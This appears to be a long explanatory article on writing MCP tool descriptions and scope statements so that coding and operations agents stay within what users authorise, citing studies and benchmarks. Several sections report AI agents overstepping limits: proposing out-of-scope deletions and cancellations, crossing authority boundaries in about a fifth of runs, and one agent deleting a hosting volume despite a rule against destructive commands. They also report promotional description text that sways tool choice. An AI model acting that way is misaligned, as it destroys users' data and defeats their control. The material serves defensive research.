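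The ranking is a judgment, and the two questions leave out how likely the wrong reading is. Pu and colleagues included this when they decided which details to remove. They multiplied a detail's importance to the task by how hard it would be to guess:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A reviewer can use the same idea to break ties, replacing importance to the task with the harm a wrong action would do. The ticket range comes last because an agent is very unlikely to misread it, even though losing the artifacts for ticket 120 could be just as permanent as any other loss. The agent is much more likely to include the colleague's nine artifacts, because the request gives it no reason to leave them out.

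## Writing and checking tool descriptions

The researcher can reword the cleanup request in a minute, but only the tool's developer can change the description "Removes old artifacts." Every agent that loads the tool reads that description. Descriptions this short are common. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a poor example from PayPal's official MCP server, where one tool's whole description is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." "Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality, in this case in a tool description.

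### What descriptions leave out

Hasan and colleagues collected advice on writing descriptions from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, research papers and Reddit threads, and reduced it to six components. They had three small models score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. Each model scored each component from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning that the basic information was there. An average below 3 counted as a defect.

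| Component | What it should cover | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Known constraints, and cases where the tool fails | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each argument means, beyond its type | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
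| Examples | One or more examples of correct use | 77.9% |

Only 2.9% of the tools had no defect at all. Companies' official servers did no better than those run by volunteers.

These rates measure how far descriptions fall short of the usual advice, not how often they mislead a model. Another low-scoring example is "Retrieves the content of a specific email." An agent would probably use that tool correctly, and omitting a caveat about reading an email rarely does much harm. But the description of a tool that deletes files may fail to mention that the deletion is permanent.

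Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conducted a much larger study, *From Docs to Descriptions*, of 10,831 public servers collected in March 2025. They used GPT-4o mini to compare tool descriptions with the code behind them and sort the problems it found, which produced 18 categories under four headings.

| Heading | Defects, with the number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behavior (931), nonexistent behavior (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behavior (72) |
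| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of what the tool does (3,572), no conditions for use (2,972), confusing conditions for use (1,583) |
| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093) or parameters (1,285), missing side effects (773), no parameter type (14) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repeated description (154) |

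The most common defect is a tool name, such as `read_file`, that other servers also use, but this only causes trouble when a user connects several of those servers at once. The 773 missing side effects and 931 undeclared behaviors are far more worrying for anybody who lets an agent change things, so a defect's frequency is a poor guide to what to fix first. The counts are also hard to turn into rates, because the paper sometimes describes them as numbers of servers and sometimes as numbers of tools.

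Hasan and colleagues found missing limitations in nearly nine out of ten tools. They gave their models only the text, so any description without limitations was marked down, whether or not the tool had any worth mentioning. Wang and colleagues instead looked for side effects that were in the code but missing from the text, and found only 773.

### What rewriting achieves

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether better descriptions help. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance and web search. The researchers first tried out the tools themselves, with at least one task that should work and one that should return nothing or an error, so that the model would not invent limitations and examples. Agents then attempted the benchmark tasks with the new descriptions.

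| Model | Tasks completed, before → after | Average steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The paper's headline figures, 5.85 percentage points more tasks completed and 67.46% more steps, are medians across these four models. Success rose in 13 of 24 combinations of model and subject area and fell in four (16.67%).

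The comparison is weaker than it looks because the "before" figures for the first three models come from the original MCP-Universe paper, and Hasan and colleagues had to switch to a different web search server. The largest drop, 9.1 points for GLM-4.5 on web search, may therefore be unrelated to the descriptions.

Only Qwen3-Next ran with both sets of descriptions. Its context window was too small for the full rewrite, so it got only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. Its task completion rate still rose by 5.6 percentage points, and its average number of steps fell by about a quarter. The paper also reports that about three-quarters of the model's tasks took more steps, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average. The best-controlled result therefore comes from a shorter rewrite, and its lower average contrasts with the extra steps that the other three models needed.

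Adding text to a tool description can lower performance. In a follow-up test that left out parts of the rewritten descriptions, GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% of the finance tasks with only the purpose and guidelines and 57.5% with all the components, a difference of four tasks out of 40. The guidelines for a stock-price tool included a useful tip about setting the end date a day late. But the limitations that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for the same tool mentioned a "contradiction" that "requires disambiguation", so the rewrite had introduced a new ambiguity. The best mix of components was different in other areas, and dropping the examples made no significant difference in any area.

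### Which tool the agent picks

Several servers often offer much the same tool, and the description largely determines which one an agent uses. Wang and colleagues kept the code of ten kinds of server fixed and varied the tool descriptions. GPT-4o mini picked a tool 17.8% of the time when the description made its purpose and conditions for use clear, and 6.2% when it did not. This 11.6-point difference was the largest among the four qualities tested. Accuracy raised selection by 8.8 points, completeness by 5.9 and conciseness by 1.5. With very short requests such as "Read file", the effect of a clear purpose grew to 14.2 points.

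In a second test, Wang and colleagues improved the description of one of five real servers with the same function. GPT-4o mini chose that server 72% of the time. The paper compares this with the 20% expected from random choice, but doesn't report how often the model chose the same servers before the rewrite.

A higher share doesn't prove that a description is more informative, though. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical tools and edited one description in each pair. An earlier version, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), has the details. When they added that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and "should be called whenever possible", GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. With "This function is actively maintained." added instead,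 the figures were 79.7% and 18.6%. Neither addition describes what the tool does. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 mostly used whichever tool came first in the list, so the researchers ran every test in both orders.

The models in both studies are old, and current ones may be harder to sway. The competing tools in these tests also did the same thing, so the choice between them had little consequence. It would be more worrying if an agent had to choose between a tool that archives files and one that deletes them, and the deletion tool had the more enthusiastic description. Neither study tested that, but the risk is a good reason to keep sales talk out of the description of any tool that can destroy something.

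### Clear descriptions that are false

One of the MCP tools that Shi and colleagues examined submits orders to a trading exchange. Its description includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution," but the code submits the order straight away.

That sentence is unambiguous, but it's false. A reviewer with a checklist would pass it, and Hasan and colleagues' scoring might well have rewarded it for describing how the tool behaves. Better wording can't fix the problem, so the developer has to add the confirmation step or delete the claim.

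Finding such faults requires comparing a tool's description with its code. Shi and colleagues' system collects the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, following helper functions up to three levels deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as contacting an outside server. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description matches the code and, separately, whether the description conflicts with it. If the answers are inconsistent, a third prompt has the model weigh the arguments for each.

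Asking both questions was important. On 400 tools that people had checked by hand, the first question alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about one in five of its alarms was false. The full procedure found 97%, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

However, the 97% is too high for the whole collection, because half of the hand-checked tools were ones the system had flagged, while in the full set it cleared about eight tools for each one it flagged. The reviewers found five mismatches among the 200 cleared tools in the sample. If that rate holds for all 15,123 cleared tools, the system missed around 380 real mismatches and caught roughly 83% of the total, so the 1,907 it reported is probably an undercount.

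Those 1,907 tools are 11.2% of the tools with a description. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Mismatches were concentrated in some servers, but 35% of the servers had at least one.

In the most common type, at 35.4%, the description lists something the tool can't do. This mostly leads to failed tasks. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. One tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploads the file to an outside service. Another saves generated code to a file, but its description doesn't mention that it also changes the file's permissions. The 24.8% leaves out some tools with undeclared side effects, because a tool can have more than one type of mismatch and Shi and colleagues counted only the main one.

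Vague descriptions were the hardest for the system to catch. In a test with artificial mismatches, it caught 26 of 40 vague descriptions and at least 38 of 40 of every other type, likely because a description like "Process some data." contains little that the code could contradict. A developer therefore needs both kinds of check, and should probably fix vague wording first because a precise sentence is easier to compare with the code.

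### Read-only and destructive labels

MCP has four annotations, which are hints about a tool that its developer can set to true or false. Two of them mark the tool as read-only or destructive.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Assumed if missing | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy things, as opposed to only adding them | True | Warn the user first |
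| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with things outside a closed system | True | Treat its output with suspicion |

When the Model Context Protocol's developers first discussed tool annotations, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. They never fully solved the problem, and left each client to decide how much weight to give the annotations. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# developers, is stricter, stating that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

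Wrongly labeling a tool read-only can do more harm than wrongly labeling it destructive. A destructive label on a harmless tool only causes an unnecessary prompt, but if a tool that deletes files is labeled read-only, the client may skip the prompt that would have let the user stop the deletion. The client therefore needs to be able to trust the read-only label, which is also the label that would save the user the most clicks.

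According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. That gives no protection against careless developers. Many mismatches between descriptions and code are probably innocent, such as when nobody updated the text. Labels can go out of date in the same way, but Shi and colleagues did not check labels.

Even a correct `destructiveHint` doesn't show how much a call will delete or whether anyone can undo the deletion. `delete_artifacts` has the same label whether a call removes one test log or the whole bucket. The maintainers also point out that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. A tool that searches email is more dangerous when the agent also has one that can send data out.

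### Inferring consequences from the text

When labels are missing, a model could try to infer what a tool can do from its description. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in preparation for a study of how people set permission rules. Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's name, description and input schema and listed the kinds of action the tool could take, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. Three people labeled the same tools from the same text.

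On 100 tools that Yan had not used to tune the instructions, the model agreed with the people about the main action for 90.0% and about the exact set of actions for 69.0%. A search for keywords like "delete" got the main action right for only 78.3% and the exact set for 43.3%, though it was tested on 120 tools that included the ones used for tuning.

The lower of the model's two scores matters more for permissions, because the secondary action may be the one the user cares about. Suppose a tool mainly creates a report but also emails it to a client. If the model lists only "create", a rule against sending anything would let the tool through. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced wrongly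 allowed tools to 11% but raised wrongly blocked ones to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates should be lower for an ordinary collection.

The test shows whether a model interprets a description the way people do, but not whether either interpretation is correct, since nobody ran the tools or looked at their code. Everyone would label the trading tool as one that spends money without learning that its confirmation step was missing.

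In one of Yan's smaller experiments, the model labeled ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The labels for the clear tools never changed, but five of the difficult tools got different action labels across runs. Developers could run the same check on a new description with little compute, and if the labels vary, the text probably needs work. Stable labels are weaker evidence that the text is clear, because a model can misread a sentence the same way every time.

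### Evidence about out-of-scope actions is scarce

None of these five studies tested whether a better description leads to fewer out-of-scope actions. Only Hasan and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks, and they measured success. Wang and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues measured which tool a model picked. Shi and colleagues compared text with code, and Yan compared a model's labels with people's. Yan's simulated rules come closest to the question of permission, but no agent acted in that test. Yan's user study counted out-of-scope actions, but those actions were scripted, and the study compared ways of approving them, not descriptions.

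The extra steps in Hasan and colleagues' results may mean that the agents were checking their work more carefully, or that they were acting on more things. The benchmark scored only the result, so its scores don't show which.

An agent will probably make fewer bad deletions if it knows that a deletion is permanent, but none of these studies tested this. The closest evidence is from AM-Bench, which changed the request and the tool descriptions together, so it is unknown how much the descriptions contributed to the rule-breaking.

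### A new description for the cleanup tool

The developer of `delete_artifacts` should start with the code. Suppose it deletes whatever is at the path it receives, including everything in a folder, and never looks at an artifact's age, so that "old" suggests a limit that doesn't exist. The developer also tries the tool on a folder of test files and finds no way to get them back. The new description could read:

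> This tool deletes the artifact at `path` from the experiment bucket. If `path` is a folder, the tool deletes everything inside it. Deletion is immediate and permanent. The tool does not check an artifact's age, its owner or whether a live service depends on it. It does not change other buckets or the tickets themselves. It is not for moving, archiving or sorting files. `list_artifacts` shows what a folder contains.

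That is 65 words in place of three.

| What the sentence covers | Words | What an agent might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect | 9 | Take "removes" to mean moving files to a trash folder |
| The default for folders | 9 | Pass a whole ticket's folder and expect the tool to pick out the old files |
| Reversibility | 5 | Delete first and check afterwards |
| Checks the tool does not make | 15 | Count on the tool to refuse a recent file or a colleague's |
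| What it never touches | 8 | Avoid the tool for fear of deleting the tickets |
| When not to use it | 11 | Delete files that the user wanted sorted or archived |
| The alternative | 8 | Guess at a folder's contents |

The longest sentence most justifies its length. An agent can look up an artifact's age or owner elsewhere, but it has no reason to if it believes the tool will check them. The sentence leaves out whether the researcher wants the colleague's files deleted, which belongs in the request because it varies by task. If the developer had to save space, they could first cut the last sentence and the one about other buckets, which total 16 words.

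The word "never" needs particular care because a false reassurance made the trading tool's description dangerous. The developer can use it here because the tool's credential covers only this bucket and gives no access to the ticket system. If the tool stayed out of other buckets only because nobody had tried to use it on them, the developer should remove the sentence.

The description omits examples because leaving them out made no significant difference in Hasan and colleagues' tests. It also deliberately omits a sentence such as "Use this tool for cleanup requests", although most advice calls for one and it would probably make agents choose the tool more often. More frequent use would be an improvement for a search tool, but an agent that uses a deletion tool too readily may destroy something, while one that overlooks it only leaves some files in place until the user asks again. Without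 the sentence, some agents will ask about, or fail to finish, a cleanup that the user plainly wanted.

The developer should also set `destructiveHint` to true, because the Model Context Protocol maintainers say clients vary in how strictly they assume that value when the label is missing.

Adding 62 words to one tool's description makes little difference, but doing so for 202 tools, the number in MCP-Universe, would add about 12,500 words. That may fill a small model's context window, and the user pays for the extra words repeatedly. It makes sense to write longer descriptions for tools that delete, send, publish or make payments, and to leave a description like "Retrieves the content of a specific email." mostly unchanged.

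Each sentence added to a description can also become false when the tool changes. If the team later gives deleted artifacts a seven-day undo period, the word "permanent" will be wrong and may lead agents to refuse harmless cleanups. Shi and colleagues advise developers to maintain the description together with the code, so whoever adds the undo period should update that sentence at the same time.

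## Stating what the agent may act on

A scope statement is a sentence added to a request to specify which objects the agent may act on, by owner, environment or component. It can identify whose files the user wants deleted, which a tool description can't do even if it includes a warning that deletion is permanent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of scope statements on both agents and permission checkers.

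### Checkers without a scope statement

The experiment tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, each on 128 operations tasks from an existing benchmark, AmPermBench. The tasks involve canceling jobs, restarting services, and deleting artifacts or branches. For each task, the benchmark lists the objects the agent may change. An action counted as out of scope if it named any other object.

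A checker's miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that it approves, and its false-block rate is the share of authorized actions that it blocks. With the original requests, the miss rates were 54% for Claude Code, 80% for Qwen Code and 93% for Codex. The checkers did block some actions, but hardly the right ones:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
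| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant, so these tasks provide no good evidence that the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart. The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions.

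Out-of-scope actions came mostly from requests that left the agent to work out its targets. When the request named the target, only one of 96 runs produced an out-of-scope proposal. When it gave a range of tickets, as the researcher's does, the share of runs with such a proposal was 38% for Claude Code, 63% for Codex and 34% for Qwen Code. Those requests included the word "my", which specifies the owner but not the environment or component. Without it, the shares were 31%, 75% and 31%, so the word made no consistent difference.

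### The rule was missing from the request

Yang and colleagues then examined what a checker would have needed to know to catch the 143 out-of-scope actions. Of these, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, a label may show that an artifact belongs to a colleague, but that is a reason to block its deletion only if the user wanted to limit the job to their own artifacts. The miss rates of 54% to 93% therefore reflect missing information in the requests more than poor judgment by the checkers.

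If the requests are at fault, a better checker shouldn't help much. The researchers re-sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

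More information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall either. The researchers ran a common checking procedure with nine models. The miss rate was 58% when the models saw only the request and the commands, 62% when they also saw the tools' output, and 59% when they saw each target's current owner and status as well. The additions cut false blocks from 25% to 16%. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

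### What one added sentence changed

The scope statements were short. The one for artifact cleanup, for example, allowed the agent to delete only artifacts that were in the development environment, belonged to a user called alex and were part of the `auth` component. Statements about branches listed protected branches instead of a component. None of the statements listed the permitted targets individually, and eight statements covered all 128 tasks.

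The researchers added the statements to the requests and had each product's checker judge the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Miss rate, before → after | False-block rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% (two runs) | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The miss rate and the false-block rate both fell, which is encouraging because a stricter checker normally misses less but blocks more. Only Codex's drop in false blocks could plausibly be chance (p = 0.057). The new miss rates are based on all 143 actions, although the paper's abstract presents them as covering the 132 that broke unstated rules.

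Claude Code's "before" figure is 67% here and 54% in the original runs because its checker isn't consistent. The checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions, given the same requests each time. With the scope statements it missed two, well below that range.

The agents improved even more than the checkers. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with scope statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which kept trying to write to memory files it had no permission to change.

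The true rate may be above zero even though none of the 384 runs produced a case. If the runs were independent, a rate of up to about 0.8% could still have produced none. They weren't fully independent, since three agents did the same tasks with the same eight statements, so the uncertainty is larger.

A more basic reason for caution is that the researchers derived the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. This also made the second round an easier test. A real user has to realize that ownership matters before writing a sentence about it, and Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or mistaken statements. They cite another 2026 experiment, *Intent Contracts*, which clarified only the terms for environments. In that experiment, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything still affected a wrong target. This suggests that a statement covering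 one of three conditions may provide less than a third of the benefit, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

AmPermBench also makes the scope ambiguous on purpose, so the 54% to 93% range is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. The experiment shows that agents and checkers mostly follow the rules stated in a request, but that these checkers can't supply rules the request leaves out.

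### Why some errors remain

Some commands don't contain enough information to check. A command to cancel a job may be just the word "cancel" and a number, with the job's owner appearing only in a list the agent looked up earlier. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the tools' output, which explains one of Claude Code's two remaining misses and five of Qwen Code's seven. In the common procedure, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations even with a scope statement. They missed 4% once they could also see the tools' output, which had not helped without a scope statement.

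The researcher's bucket has this problem too, because a path such as `experiments/ticket-104/run-3` includes the ticket but not the owner or the environment. A checker that receives only the call to `delete_artifacts` can't determine whether the path meets the conditions, however well the researcher writes them. The team has to either give the checker access to the bucket's listing or put the owner and environment in the folder names.

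Codex's errors have a different cause. Its checker rates how well the request authorizes an action and, separately, how risky the action is. It approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorized because they seemed unlikely to do much harm. In the second run with scope statements, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

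Allowing an action without permission because it is low risk is a defensible policy for some users, but it isn't what a scope statement requires. Better wording won't fix this, because the checker already understood the statement. The product's rules must specify whether low risk can make up for missing permission.

### How to write a scope statement

The experiment's statements covered the environment, the owner and the component. Naming the permitted operation would also help, because a verb like "clean up" doesn't specify one.

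| Part | Loose wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "our artifacts" | "artifacts whose owner is `rkim`" |
| Environment | "the test stuff" | "in the development area" |
| Component | "the search work" | "labeled `ranking`" |
| Operation | "clean up" | "delete, but do not move or overwrite" |

Each condition should depend on something the agent can look up. The word "my" works only if the agent knows the user's account name, and even then the owner field may contain the automated account that created the file. Labeling a folder as a copy also doesn't prove that it is separate from the live project. The folder that led to the loss of 48,000 files was a copy, but it contained links to the live project.

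Conditions also cover objects that the writer has forgotten or never knew about. That makes them suitable for a large cleanup, but naming the objects is safer when there are only a few. Requests that named the objects produced one out-of-scope proposal in 96 runs.

Suppose that the researcher's account is `rkim` and that all 26 of the researcher's own artifacts belong to a project called `ranking`. The revised request could read:

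> Delete experiment artifacts for tickets 100 to 120. Delete an artifact only if all of these are true:
> - its owner is `rkim`
> - it is in the development area
> - it is labeled `ranking`
> - nobody has opened it since June 1, 2026
>
> You may list and read the other artifacts in the bucket, but do not move, change or delete them.

The date replaces "stale", and because it applies to each artifact, it no longer matters whether the experiment itself is still running. Assuming that all forty artifacts are older than that, the conditions narrow the job as follows:

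| Conditions | Artifacts the agent may delete |
|---|---|
| Original request | 40 |
| In development | 35 |
| Owner is `rkim` | 26 to 31, depending on who owns the 5 in production |
| Owner is `rkim` and in development | 26 |
| All four conditions | 26 |

The project label and the date don't exclude any artifacts today, but they guard against an artifact filed under the wrong ticket or a recent run that the researcher forgot about. If the researcher and the colleague had agreed to clear out the tickets together, the first condition would name both accounts, and the total would be 35, provided the colleague's artifacts also have the `ranking` label. The researcher still has to decide whose artifacts to include, but writing the statement makes that decision hard to overlook.

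### Three ways to treat silence

Every request leaves something out. The agent might treat whatever the text doesn't mention as forbidden, treat it as allowed, or do what a reasonable reader would infer. These defaults give different answers for the forty artifacts, depending on how much the researcher has written:

| Default | Original request | Request plus "You may delete my artifacts in development" | Full statement above |
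|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden unless stated | 40, or none if the text has to name its targets | 26 | 26 |
| Allowed unless forbidden | 40, and anything else in the bucket | 40, and anything else in the bucket | 26 |
| What a reasonable reader would infer | 26, 35 or 40, depending on what the reader knows | 26 | 26 |

The strictest default doesn't protect the colleague's nine artifacts, because the original request covers them with the phrase "the stale experiment artifacts for tickets 100 to 120." The default would protect them only if it required more specific permission, as Anthropic's auto mode does when it doesn't accept "You can force-push" without the name of a branch. A rule like that would probably permit no deletions at all under the researcher's request.

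The last column shows why it helps to end with a prohibition. Permission to delete some artifacts doesn't by itself forbid the agent to delete others, and readers may or may not assume that it does. "Do not move, change or delete them" makes the prohibition explicit.

### Unclear instructions in agency law

Agency law has rules for people who act for others on incomplete instructions. The usual reference in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, so it doesn't govern software directly. However, Zhang and colleagues based AuthorizationBench on the Restatement's idea of delegation.

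Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, quotes a legal rule on what an agent may do. If the agent knows what the person giving the instructions (the principal) means by them, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instructions mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean, given the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal. The agent may also take actions "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act.

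The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) quotes the reasoning that when a principal wants something done, it is "natural to assume" that the principal also wants the necessary steps taken. Somebody who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy gasoline at the principal's expense.

The implied authority has limits. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent hired to buy rare gaming books may sign a purchase agreement, but not one that requires arbitration of the buyer's unrelated claims against the seller over bullying at school. The example resembles a 2018 case in which a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

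In another Open Casebook example, an administrative assistant buys the boss a $5 coffee on the boss's account because of something in a magazine article. The assistant probably lacks actual authority, since the idea came from the article and not from anything the boss had said or done. Language models face a similar problem because their sense of what people usually mean by "clean up" comes from text that strangers wrote. That knowledge helps a model understand ordinary words, but it is poor evidence that this particular user wants a colleague's files deleted.

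Some of the 132 actions in the permission-checker experiment may have been authorized under the Restatement's standard, which depends on what the agent could reasonably have understood. The benchmark instead applied rules that the agent couldn't see. An agent that deleted an artifact within the ticket range, with no hint that ownership mattered, would have a decent argument that it was authorized.

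However, courts mostly apply these rules after an agent has acted, to decide who bears a loss or whether a contract is binding. A court can free a principal from an agreement the agent had no authority to sign, but it can't restore a deleted file, so a user has more reason than a court to insist on certainty beforehand.

### Developers' written rules

In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule on scope to its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the model to a consultant with a scope of work, who may act only with the client's "explicit or implicit agreement".

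In the October version, OpenAI (2025) said the agreement should cover which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to stop and ask. A product's design could set the scope, or the model could propose one. For example, when asked to book a business trip to London, the model replies with the dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit, and waits for the user to agree. Once the scope was settled, the model could never go beyond it, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's interest.

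The same version told the model to follow the spirit of instructions and to fill in missing details. Where the user's goals were unclear, the model was supposed to minimize the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. In one example close to the researcher's request, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. A model that starts deleting at once breaks the rule, even though the user asked for deletion. The model had to stay strictly within the scope of the request, but it had to use judgment to work out what that scope was.

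OpenAI has since put more weight on that judgment. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that agents are expected to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

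Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar overall. But the rule on controlling side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority, is now a default that users can explicitly override. The new version also adds a note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. It includes a warning against treating the model's prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. This warning applies when instructions are silent, because an agent that deletes something nobody mentioned is inferring that the user would have agreed.

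Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as emphasizing character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. An approach based on character presumably relies more on the model's sense of what a considerate person would do with an unmentioned file. But Anthropic also uses rules, such as the one in its permission checker about naming the branch before a force-push.

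### Choosing a default

The argument for forbidding whatever the text doesn't mention is that omissions do less harm under this default. A user who leaves something out usually gets an unfinished job, whereas under other defaults the user may lose a file. Omissions are hard to notice, so the default should be safe for cases nobody thought of. Agents can't be relied on to be cautious themselves, since in both UnderSpecBench and AuthorizationBench they were about as likely to go ahead when the possible harm was greater as when it was smaller.

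Taken literally, though, the rule is unworkable. Open Casebook asks whether someone who wants their brakes repaired must authorize the half-inch socket and which way to turn it. An agent that needed permission for every such detail would stop constantly. OpenAI warned in 2025 that making users confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. Users may also lose patience and write "do whatever you need to", which permits far more than a reasonable reader would have inferred from the original request.

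Letting an agent do whatever its instructions don't forbid looks reckless given incidents like the one at PocketOS, where an agent with a rule against destructive Git commands deleted a volume at a hosting company. A list of prohibitions protects only against the mistakes its author imagined. But this default is reasonable when the agent is experimenting in a disposable copy and has no credentials for anything live. It can't do much damage there, and further restrictions mostly slow it down. Somebody should verify that the copy is truly separate before relying on it.

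Most people already expect a reasonable reading when they give each other instructions. A reasonable reading is the only one of the three defaults that lets the driver buy gasoline and stops the lawyer from signing away a client's rights without anybody having to foresee either case. But the user can't tell in advance where the boundary will fall. Experienced readers split almost evenly over what a simple "if" sentence implied, and an agent often knows less about the team than any of its members. AuthorizationBench gives some idea of how often agents overstep, since its agents had to infer the boundary in every task and crossed it in about a fifth of the runs.

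A team doesn't have to use the same default for everything. It seems sensible to let the agent infer the steps that only involve looking, since listing a bucket rarely hurts anyone, and to require explicit permission for whatever it changes, deletes or sends. The team could put this in its standing instructions:

> Read and list whatever the task needs, except credentials and personal data. Do not change, delete, send or publish an object unless the request names it or gives conditions the object meets. If you cannot tell whether an object meets a condition, treat the object as not covered.

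The last sentence covers artifacts with no owner label, which the agent would leave in place. If half the artifacts in a bucket had no label, the agent would leave half the cleanup undone, and the team would have to label those artifacts or accept a looser rule.

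## When the agent should ask, and how people answer

An agent could ask the researcher about unlabeled artifacts instead of leaving them in place. This helps only if the agent notices that it should ask and the researcher pays attention to the question.

### Missing facts and missing permission

An agent may ask the user for a fact ("Which of the two files named `final_report.pdf` do you mean?") or for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). Pochampally (2026) points out in *DelegationBench*, a test of when agents should check with the user, that missing facts and missing permission need different fixes. Somebody can supply a missing fact in the request or put it where the agent will find it, but permission may be missing even when the agent knows every fact. For example, the bucket's listing shows which nine artifacts belong to the researcher's colleague, but not whether the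 agent may delete them.

The difference also affects what an answer settles. Pochampally had models carry out tasks with simulated tools and, whenever a run ended in a question, replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." In 120 of the 227 runs analyzed, the agent asked a simple permission question, and in 117 of those it then went ahead. The other 107 questions offered alternatives, asked about timing, or mixed a request for permission with a request for information. "Yes" doesn't answer "Should I delete them now or after tonight's backup?", and only a third of the timing questions led to action. After mixed questions, the agent went ahead 75% of the time, presumably by choosing the missing detail itself.

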